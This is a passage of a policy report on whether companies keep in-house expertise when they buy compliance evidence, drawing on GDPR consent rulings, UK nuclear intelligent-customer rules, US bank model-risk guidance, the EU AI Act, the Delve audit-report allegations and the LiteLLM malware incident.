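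On 14 May 2025, the Belgian Market Court annulled the regulator's decision because of a procedural fault, but confirmed the breaches and the fine. It also narrowed the regulator's findings, holding IAB Europe jointly responsible for handling users' preferences within the framework but not for what happens in the advertising auctions. In MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025), Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that the consent system deceived hundreds of millions of Europeans. The ruling was about version 2.0 of the framework, however, and the industry had by then moved on to version 2.2 (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

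The latest ruling, on 7 January 2026, was in IAB Europe's favour. The Market Court annulled the regulator's January 2023 approval of the association's plan because the plan covered processing for which IAB Europe wasn't responsible. According to IAB Europe (2026), the court also found that the regulator hadn't let the association present its case before approving the plan. The regulator now has to decide again, on a narrower basis.

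A website owner that adopted the framework early could have waited years to learn whether the consent it collected was valid, and may still not know. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* notes that the Belgian court didn't directly address the responsibilities of the framework's other participants. The owner remains responsible for how it uses visitors' data, even though the fault was in a component it didn't design and couldn't change.

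Shared components also change how failures are distributed. Suppose 100 websites each write their own consent system, and each has a 10% chance of getting the law wrong. About ten will be wrong, in different ways, and the chance that all 100 are right is tiny:

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003.

If a hundred companies all use one component with a 10% chance of error, the expected number of failures is ten, the same as if each used a separate component with that chance of error. With the shared component, though, there is a 90% chance that none fails and a 10% chance that all do. But experts probably built the shared component, so its chance of error may be well below 10%, and its owner can repair it for everybody with one update.

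A shared component does less for the customers' knowledge. With 100 separate systems, somebody at each website has had to think about what valid consent means, and the 90 that got it right could help the ten that didn't. With the shared component, customers can install version 2.2 without thinking about that. An AI compliance vendor whose software writes risk lists for 1,000 developers is in the position IAB Europe was in. If its software overlooks a risk, that risk will probably be missing from all the developers' files, and a regulator who compares them will find that they agree and may be wrongly reassured.

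### The intelligent customer

Under the GDPR, a company has to work out for itself that it needs to understand what it buys, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, states this explicitly. According to its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, a licensee (an organisation with permission to run a nuclear site) must understand its plant's design and safety case, and must keep enough competent people in its own organisation to control any work it contracts out.

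ONR breaks this competence into steps. The licensee has to know when it needs work done, specify the work, set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and review the result before accepting it. Inspectors can ask about each step, for example how the licensee wrote the specification, why it chose that contractor, and how it decided that the finished work was good enough.

ONR allows licensees to use contractors, even to prepare safety cases. The licensee must be able to check that the contractor used a suitable method and the right data and assumptions. It needs to know the limits of the analysis well enough to challenge it, and it should be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator, but it need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself. By the same standard, the lender from earlier could have an outside firm run the tests on old loans, as long as an employee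 could explain why the model overstates the risk for people with short credit histories and which applicants the tests left out.

ONR's definition of "inside" is fairly loose, so the rule is not the ban on outsourcing expertise that people sometimes describe. ONR prefers direct employees but accepts staff on loan from a parent company and "embedded" contractors who are trained by the licensee and work under its rules and culture. The licensee then has to show that these people can't all leave at once without a plan to replace their knowledge. Being on the payroll matters only as a guide to whether the organisation can rely on the person.

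Much of the guide is about people leaving. Licensees keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills they need for safety, including which posts act as intelligent customer. They are supposed to identify roles that depend on a single person and arrange cover or a successor. Before contracting out a major part of its technical work, a licensee should assess the long-term effect on its expertise and share the assessment with ONR. The board, which ONR regards as the ultimate intelligent customer, should scrutinise such decisions too.

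At the start of a new power station project, the company that designed the reactor understands it far better than the future operator does. ONR accepts this at first but expects a plan for transferring that knowledge to the operator during construction, and it always regards the designer as an outside resource. The recruitment company would be in a similar position if it built its tool on a language model from a much larger developer, but no regulator would ask it for such a plan.

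The guide lists events to which decisions about contractors contributed, including problems building reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster. These events are reasons to have a rule, but they don't show that the rule prevents accidents, and none of them happened at a nuclear site that ONR licensed. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that comparing countries with and without the rule would take a very long time to show whether it works.

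The better argument for requiring a company to keep the knowledge in-house is that it changes what an inspector checks. A privacy regulator can ask to see an impact assessment, which a consultant may have written, while a nuclear inspector can ask a named person to defend the safety case, which is difficult for someone who has only signed it. The Nimrod's project team would probably have struggled to do this, since nobody there had read the reports carefully.

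The licence also gives the inspector leverage because its conditions, unlike the guide for inspectors, are law. One condition in every nuclear site licence requires the licensee to maintain enough staff and money to operate safely. ONR oversees only a few dozen sites, so it can get to know each of them. A regulator with thousands of AI developers to cover might end up checking only that each had an "intelligent customer" on its organisation chart.

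### Fifteen years of in-house knowledge at American banks

American bank regulators applied the same idea to statistical models, which banks use to approve loans, price assets and estimate losses. In April 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued guidance that is closer to AI than anything in the nuclear rules. A bank could pay outsiders to validate a model, or check independently that it was sound. But OCC (2011) expected a "designated internal party" to be able to understand and evaluate the results, confirm that the outsiders had done the agreed work, and follow up the problems they found.

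The guidance set similar expectations for models a bank bought. The vendor should explain the design, the test results and the limitations. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs and see how the outputs changed, or compare the model with another one. The bank also had to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers. It was to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case the contract ended or the vendor went out of business.

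Two of the regulators' smaller recommendations to banks also suit AI developers. The first is to give people who know a model well incentives to document it, because they may not see the value of doing so. The second is to study "overrides", the cases in which staff rejected a model's answer, since frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong with the model. The recruitment company could do this by looking at every low-ranked applicant whom a recruiter decided to interview anyway.

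In January 2012, soon after the guidance came out, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model of how much its portfolio might lose on a bad day. An employee had built the model, and the bank's own reviewers had approved it. It ran partly on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which is half as large. The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The unit lost about $6 billion that year, in what the press called the "London Whale" affair. Bad trading decisions caused the loss, but the model understated the risk as it built up.

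The regulators had warned in 2011 that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk". JPMorgan had ample in-house staff, and its reviewers still missed the error. This is a poor test of the new regime, because it is a single case from the first year and banks spent the following years building up their model-review teams. But it does show that employees who are able to understand a model may not have examined it closely.

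On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, omits the designated internal party, the advice to hold as much knowledge in-house as possible, and the contingency plans for losing a vendor. Banks that use outside help should keep "proper oversight" of it and fit the work into their wider risk management. Banks should still develop an understanding of the models they buy, and reviewers should still have the expertise, independence and standing to challenge a model.

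Regulators have also weakened the guidance. It sets no enforceable standards, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing, though they plan to ask for comments on them. So an American bank that buys an AI agent to handle loan applications has less specific official advice about what its staff should understand than a bank buying a credit score had in 2011.

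There is a case for the change. A small bank with three simple models may have spent a lot on validation and learned nothing from it, and some of the work done under the old guidance was probably just paperwork. The agencies also reasonably argue that a review's value depends more on its rigour than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. But someone still has to read even a rigorous outside review, and the new guidance drops the clause that provided for this.

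### What the EU AI Act requires of the developer

The AI Act resembles the GDPR more than the nuclear rules. Its duties fall mainly on the "provider", roughly what this report calls the developer. The definition also includes a company that has a system developed by somebody else and sells it under its own name. A provider of a high-risk system therefore need not have built any of it, and could in principle know much less about it than its supplier does.

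By signing the declaration of conformity, the provider takes responsibility for the system, but it may buy the risk lists, tests and drafting that support the declaration. If another company supplies parts of the system, the two must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give, so that the provider can comply. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, must also give companies that build on it enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

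These clauses get information to the provider, but none of them ensures that anyone there understands it. The closest thing to a general rule requiring such understanding is Article 4, on "AI literacy". The version the EU adopted in 2024 required companies to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI for them, knew enough about AI. In late 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement from governments. Even the original wording would have allowed a provider to send all its staff on a half-day course and employ nobody who could explain why the recruitment tool misreads two-column CVs.

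The Act demands more knowledge from customers and assessors than from providers. Customers who use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the provider must design the system so that those people can understand its limitations. Notified bodies must have enough internal competence to evaluate work that others do for them. This is effectively an intelligent-customer rule, but it applies only to the assessors, not to the companies they assess.

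The EU overhauled its medical device rules in 2017, partly in response to the PIP breast implant scandal, and now requires a manufacturer to have at least one qualified person within its organisation who is responsible for regulatory compliance. Small firms may instead use an outsider who is permanently available to them. European lawmakers could have included a similar requirement for developers in the AI Act, but they did not. Even for medical devices, the qualified person needs expertise in regulation and may know little about how the device fails.

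A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details for the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Developers who follow its safety chapter assess severe risks before release and report on them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. They also make people at several levels of the company clearly responsible for those risks and give them adequate resources, including access to information.

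The code generally requires independent outside evaluations as well as the company's own, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This is probably the code's most useful requirement for keeping knowledge inside, because a developer that has to run its own tests can't outsource all of its testing to METR or Accenture. But the code covers only the largest developers, which already have the most experts. The recruitment company has no equivalent duty to do its own testing alongside a vendor's.

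The EU's duties for general-purpose models came first. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review. So there is no record yet of how regulators will enforce the documentation duties, and vendors have more than a year to sell technical files before any regulator asks to see one.

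### Better rules, or only clearer ones?

The regimes differ a good deal in what they ask of the people inside.

| Rules | What an outsider may do | What somebody inside must be able to do | What a regulator would most naturally check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Act as DPO, draft impact assessments, supply consent tools | Nothing specific, beyond showing that the company complies | Documents, and whether the DPO is independent |
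| UK nuclear guidance | Most work, including detailed safety analysis | Specify, challenge and accept the work, and present the safety case | Whether named people can explain their decisions |
| US bank guidance, 2011 to 2026 | Validate models | Understand and evaluate the outsider's results | Validation reports and who followed them up |
| US bank guidance since April 2026 | Validate models | Oversee the work and develop an understanding of bought models | Unsafe practices, not departures from the guidance |
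| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most testing and drafting | Nothing specific for the developer's own engineers | The technical file and quality management system |

The evidence that the explicit rules keep knowledge inside a company is weaker than their wording suggests. Nobody has used comparable tests to measure what engineers at British nuclear sites and at GDPR-regulated companies know about their own systems. The sectors also differ in many other ways. Nuclear operators are rich, closely watched and very afraid of accidents, so they would probably keep more experts than a website owner even without ONR's guide.

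The GDPR evidence does support the conclusion that responsibility and the threat of large fines aren't enough to make most customers check what they have bought. About 85% of the consent pop-ups in the 2025 study failed minimum conditions that any visitor could check in under a minute. A recruitment company's impact ratio or list of risks is much harder to check than whether a pop-up has a reject button. If the threat of a fine doesn't get companies to add that button, it seems unlikely to get them to make sure an engineer understands a vendor's risk assessment, unless inspections are far more frequent.

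An explicit rule might do better at keeping knowledge inside because a manager who wants to cut specialists has to explain the cut to somebody. Under the GDPR or the AI Act, a manager whose company buys its evidence can dismiss the last person who understands it without breaking any specific clause, and the files will look the same afterwards. A nuclear manager who did so would leave a gap on the baseline. This helps even if nobody learns anything from the rule, because keeping people is often easier than replacing what they knew.

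It also suggests that the wording of a rule matters less than whether the regulator talks to the staff. The AI Act's regulators could do some of this without new legislation. A regulator examining the recruitment company's file could ask the engineers, without the vendor in the room, which risks on the list worry them and what they changed as a result. The GDPR's regulators have similar powers but have mostly used them to look at documents and reporting lines.

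American banks may now be a better test than any comparison between industries. The requirement for an internal reader lasted fifteen years and ended for every bank on the same day, for reasons unrelated to any one bank's competence. If the rule kept those readers in place, their numbers should fall over the next few years, most of all at banks that use outside validators. If their numbers don't fall, banks presumably found the readers worth having, and the rule described good practice more than it caused it. It is also possible that the regulators' critics were right and many of the readers had only been signing the reports.

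## Can a company tell when the evidence it bought is hollow?

A company can have an employee read the evidence it buys, but this only helps if the employee can recognise a worthless report. In 2026 anonymous critics accused Delve, an American compliance start-up, of selling fake audit reports to hundreds of companies, several of them AI developers. Delve denies the accusation. The dispute shows in unusual detail what buyers of compliance evidence knew and what they could have found out.

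### What Delve sold

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve helped companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, the US law on health records. It promised that AI would cut the work from months to days.

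DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), a harshly critical Substack article, gives the most detailed description of the product. Its anonymous author worked for one customer and compared experiences with users at several others. Delve first quoted the customer $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a penetration test, in which specialists would spend 200 hours trying to break into the customer's systems.

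The software presented a list of tasks, most of them forms with the answers already filled in. Delve supplied finished policies and recommended adopting them unchanged. The customer accepted ten default risks for its risk assessment, and prepared responses to three imaginary incidents for its security incident exercise. The form for board meetings contained minutes covering everything from the budget to succession planning, with blanks for the date, the attendees and any action items. DeepDelver's company filled in the blanks for a meeting that never took place.

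All this took about four hours, plus two for each employee. At that rate, the recruitment company, which has eight employees, would need 20 hours. When DeepDelver's company later did the work properly, it took more than 200 hours.

### From the leak to the lawsuits

In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email. The sender claimed that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to customers' draft audit reports open to the public, and was writing those reports itself instead of leaving them to the auditors. Kaushik, the chief executive, replied that human error had exposed an internal document, but that the email's claims were false and customers' reports were valid. DeepDelver published the full accusations in March and reproduced the reply.

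On 20 March, Delve said in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that independent, licensed auditors issued all final reports and that its templates were only starting points. Four days later, it offered customers free new audits, free penetration tests and formal letters from their auditors. In early April, Kaushik apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, saying the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and had halted any automation that touched the audits. But Kaushik also blamed a malicious attacker, who had supposedly bought Delve's product under false pretences and taken its data.

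Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped the company. Inc. reported that three of Delve's better-known customers, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, were moving to rivals. No court, regulator or professional accounting body seems to have ruled on the fraud allegations since. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests.

| Subject | DeepDelver's account | Delve's account | What neither side disputes |
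| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made policies, minutes and forms | Fake evidence that Delve urged customers to accept unchanged | Starting points that customers had to review and finish | Delve supplied them already written |
| Draft audit reports | The drafts already held the auditor's tests and conclusions | Auditors tested the controls afterwards and issued the final reports | Customers received a draft before the final report |
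| Shared wording | Delve copied it from a master template | Overlap is normal, because standards fix the controls and auditors provide templates | The reports overlap |
| Audit firms | They signed whatever Delve sent them | They were independent and accredited | Delve later dropped some of them |
| The spreadsheet | Delve left it open to the public | A mistake exposed it (December); an attacker took it (April) | It was Delve's |

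The most important disagreement is about what the auditors did between the draft and the final report. DeepDelver compared some leaked drafts with the final versions that customers later published and found that the only change was a digital signature. An auditor could test everything and find nothing to change, but it is much harder to believe that this happened at every company.

### One report and 494 reports

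The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for an oddly worded sentence about software that scans employees' devices, and found it in 493. The count covers only that sentence, which is in the part where each company describes itself, and doesn't show that the 493 reports were identical, as people sometimes assume. Delve says that companies adopting the same controls will use similar language, which is a fair explanation for the shared sentence.

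It is a weaker answer to what DeepDelver found in the test results. The leak contained 259 Type 2 reports, each covering three months. According to all 259, the company had no security incidents, so the auditor could not test how it handled them. The reports also recorded no significant changes to key staff and no lost customers at any of the companies.

Each statement is believable about one company. Suppose that 95% of companies go three months without a significant change among their key people, which is generous for start-ups. The chance that all 259 do so, if their staffing decisions are independent, is

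0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about one in 600,000. A customer holding one report would have seen a sentence that was probably true. Anybody holding all of them would have seen something close to impossible.

Customers seldom hold more than one of these reports, because SOC 2 reports contain sensitive details and companies usually share them only in confidence. Delve and the audit firms could see the pattern, and perhaps so could a large corporation that collects such reports from dozens of suppliers, if the same person read several of them. Part of the pattern was public even before the leak. Delve hosted "trust pages" on which customers advertised their security, and DeepDelver later found the same 51 controls on 321 of the 322 pages that covered only SOC 2. That overlap isn't damning in itself, since some controls, such as cutting off the accounts of people who leave, apply to every company.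 But DeepDelver's company had a page full of completed controls before it had done any work.

A customer could also have found false statements without comparing anything. According to DeepDelver's own report, the auditor had inspected agreements with a sample of new contractors and confirmed that some board members were independent of management. But the company had no contractors, and its board consisted of the founders. Using the invented figure of 95%, about 13 of the 259 companies had made a significant staff change, though their reports recorded none. Anyone at those companies who read the whole report could have caught the error.

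A better description did not necessarily lead to a better audit. DeepDelver singles out Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, which wrote a detailed description of its systems to replace the stock one. The tests and conclusions in its report were still the same as everyone else's, and many of the security measures it had described went untested.

### Who was deceived, and who knew

DeepDelver's company was also at fault. Its new policies described software that managed every laptop centrally, when employees actually changed the settings by hand and uploaded screenshots. The staff knew this was wrong but adopted the policies anyway, because "we simply didn't have the bandwidth to rewrite them all manually". When a large customer later sent a security questionnaire, Delve's AI answered about 70% of it from the policies. "We kept our mouths shut," DeepDelver writes, though the answers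 sent to the customer described laptop software and a 200-hour penetration test that didn't exist.

Kaushik cites the same 70% as evidence that Delve's AI works. Both can be right, because the AI may have answered quickly and faithfully from false documents.

The company seems to have been deceived about other things. It believed that independent auditors would examine its evidence, and Delve told it that no customer had ever failed an audit. It had also forgotten to put some employees through the required checks, and DeepDelver alleges that Delve marked those employees as finished, with identical evidence for each. So a buyer can know that its policies are inaccurate without knowing how the audit works. DeepDelver's article doesn't always separate what customers knew from what they didn't, and in places it says they made their claims in good faith.

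A false policy can also leave a company knowing less than it would with no policy at all. The employee who clicked "accept" knew there was no laptop software, but a salesperson who sent out the questionnaire might not have known, and an engineer who joined two years later would have had good reason to trust the policy. If somebody then lost a laptop, the engineer might assume that the company could wipe it remotely.

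The problem at DeepDelver's company came to light when other companies asked questions. Some large customers hardly looked at the SOC 2 report, but others asked for the penetration test report or the latest risk assessment, and the company had nothing honest to send. It lost several deals and spent the 200 hours trying to save the rest. This fits the finding from Chinese ISO 9001 companies that customers who check on a supplier get more than a certificate. It also partly fits the view that motive is to blame, since DeepDelver admits the company wanted to get the job done quickly and move on.

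Other buyers may have been in a better position. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), posted the day after the company learned of the accusations, states that the company's security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. If so, Scape lost the value of a report but none of its security. But every Delve customer had a reason to say this, and the statement alone doesn't show whether it is true.

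Nobody knows how many of Delve's 1,700 or more customers were deceived, how many knew the evidence was hollow, and how many had sound security. DeepDelver heard from people unhappy enough to investigate. The law may not treat these groups very differently. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

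### LiteLLM and the poisoned release

LiteLLM is software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. The company behind it advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, and Delve had handled the certification work. LiteLLM's users received malware on 24 March 2026, the same day Delve offered its customers free new audits.

TechInformed reports that attackers put malicious code into Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's release system ran automatically. Two poisoned versions of LiteLLM then appeared on PyPI, the public store where programmers get Python software. The malware collected passwords and cloud credentials. PyPI blocked the poisoned versions after about 40 minutes. A week later people were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. That rate would mean nearly 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of those may have been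 of older versions. A researcher at another firm noticed the attack because a bug in the malware made it crash.

The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner whose maintainer, the security firm Aqua, had lost control of its releases five days earlier. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* explains that these certificates are supposed to show that a company has strong policies that make such incidents less likely. But an honest auditor would normally count running a security scanner in a company's favour, so the breach alone doesn't show that bad certification let the attackers in.

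LiteLLM named three weaknesses that made the damage worse: several jobs shared one build environment, the release system kept permanent passwords where other tools could read them, and it did not lock Trivy to a specific version. A thorough reviewer might have questioned any of these, and SOC 2 has a criterion on managing suppliers. But SOC 2 auditors test the controls a company lists, and the list need not go into that much detail. Nobody has shown that a better audit would have found the weaknesses, or that LiteLLM's staff knew about them before the attack.

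Security incidents among Delve's customers could also be coincidence. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reported in April that Delve had also handled certification for Context AI, whose own incident led to a breach at the web hosting company Vercel. If 1% of companies have a serious, publicised incident each year, 1,700 customers would have 17 a year, or between one and two a month, so two in about a month would be unremarkable. Reporters were also looking for Delve's name by then. Showing that Delve's customers were less secure would require comparing them with similar customers of a rival.

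The attack still affected other companies. Fortune (2026) reported a linked breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of the lawsuits against Mercor also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve as defendants. Someone may eventually have to testify under oath in that case about what the certificates were based on.

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the affected passwords, hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate, and changed parts of its release process. On 30 March it said it would get certified again, using the compliance company Vanta and independent auditors. The changes to the release process should make another attack harder, while the new certificate is mainly for its customers.

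### Checks a buyer could have made

When the recruitment company receives a draft SOC 2 report from a vendor like Delve, it can first check who wrote the conclusions. If the draft contained test results before the company had described its systems, those results can't have come from testing them. DeepDelver found leaked drafts that already contained the auditor's conclusions, although the customer had not yet filled in its description, network diagram or signature. Small details can also reveal the order of events. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the conclusions.

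The company should then talk to the auditor without the vendor. It could ask which records the auditor sampled, which evidence they rejected, and why. An auditor who did the work can answer easily. In March, Delve promised that customers and auditors would communicate directly in shared channels, which implied that at least some customers could not do so before.

A company can also check whether the document describes its own systems. Naming them isn't enough, because software can fill in names. DeepDelver found the same paragraphs about network security in reports for customers of different cloud providers, with only the provider's name changed. A better test is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether anything becomes false. Most of Delve's stock text could be moved into a competitor's file unchanged, like the references to walruses that appeared in four oil companies'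 spill plans. But this test is becoming less useful, because an AI agent that can read the company's code could supply the specific details too.

Asking staff to explain the document is a good test no matter who wrote it. Delve's Type 2 reports included a finding that the auditor had seen daily scans of whether computers had the latest security updates. A manager could ask who receives the results and what last Tuesday's scan found. At DeepDelver's company, those questions would have quickly revealed that there was no scan. For the recruitment tool, the manager might pick one of the vendor's risks and ask an engineer when it last happened, or what the team would do if it did. An engineer who answers "I don't think that can happen here, but this other thing does" has shown that the file is poor but the company's knowledge is good.

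A buyer could also test the process by leaving out one required record on purpose and seeing whether anybody asks for it. If the item turns green anyway, the other green items mean very little. A record of no failures, which Delve's sales staff presented as a strength, should also have worried buyers, because companies getting audited for the first time usually have something to fix.

These checks take little effort, but they need somebody who knows the company and wants the answer. That person doesn't need much expertise to notice, for example, that the auditor has praised a board meeting that never happened. DeepDelver's company went ahead even though Delve's own AI assistant told the user more than half the time that the evidence in the platform wasn't sufficient.

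A company can't rely on a good auditor to detect hollow evidence. Prescient Assurance, a reputable firm, audited Lovable, and DeepDelver thought the firm's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. But the report included Delve's stock description, which listed security measures that Prescient's tests did not cover. Prescient could vouch only for what it tested, and Lovable's own engineers were better placed to notice that the rest was boilerplate.

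### What honest automation looks like

Delve is right that templates are normal. Most small software companies need much the same controls, and a company learns little from rewording the rule that staff must use strong passwords. Oliver, who had not verified the accusations, argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the industry had already turned SOC 2 into a box-ticking exercise. If so, a customer loses nothing of value by avoiding 100 hours of copying text.

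Software can also collect better evidence than people do. An employee's screenshot shows one laptop at one moment, and the ones DeepDelver describes did not show whose laptop it was. A program that reads every laptop's settings each night would show when a setting changed. Thoropass, whose own accounting firm does the audits, assigns an auditor on the first day and lets a customer reuse the same evidence for several standards. Its customers report finishing SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster, according to YesPress. If the full 60% applied to staff time, DeepDelver's 200 hours would fall to 80, which is still a lot of work.

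Delve says it had more than 600 automated tests and over 120 integrations with other companies' software. DeepDelver counted 14 that worked and describes the rest as upload forms. A customer could check its own integrations by changing a setting in a connected system, such as switching off backups on a test database, and seeing whether any of Delve's tests fail.

Useful automation sometimes finds problems. DeepDelver's company had a few laptops that couldn't encrypt their disks, so a thief could have read whatever was on them. The company typed its own evidence into forms, and its report listed no problems. A tool that read the laptops directly would have listed the unencrypted ones on the first day, and somebody would have had to decide whether to replace them.
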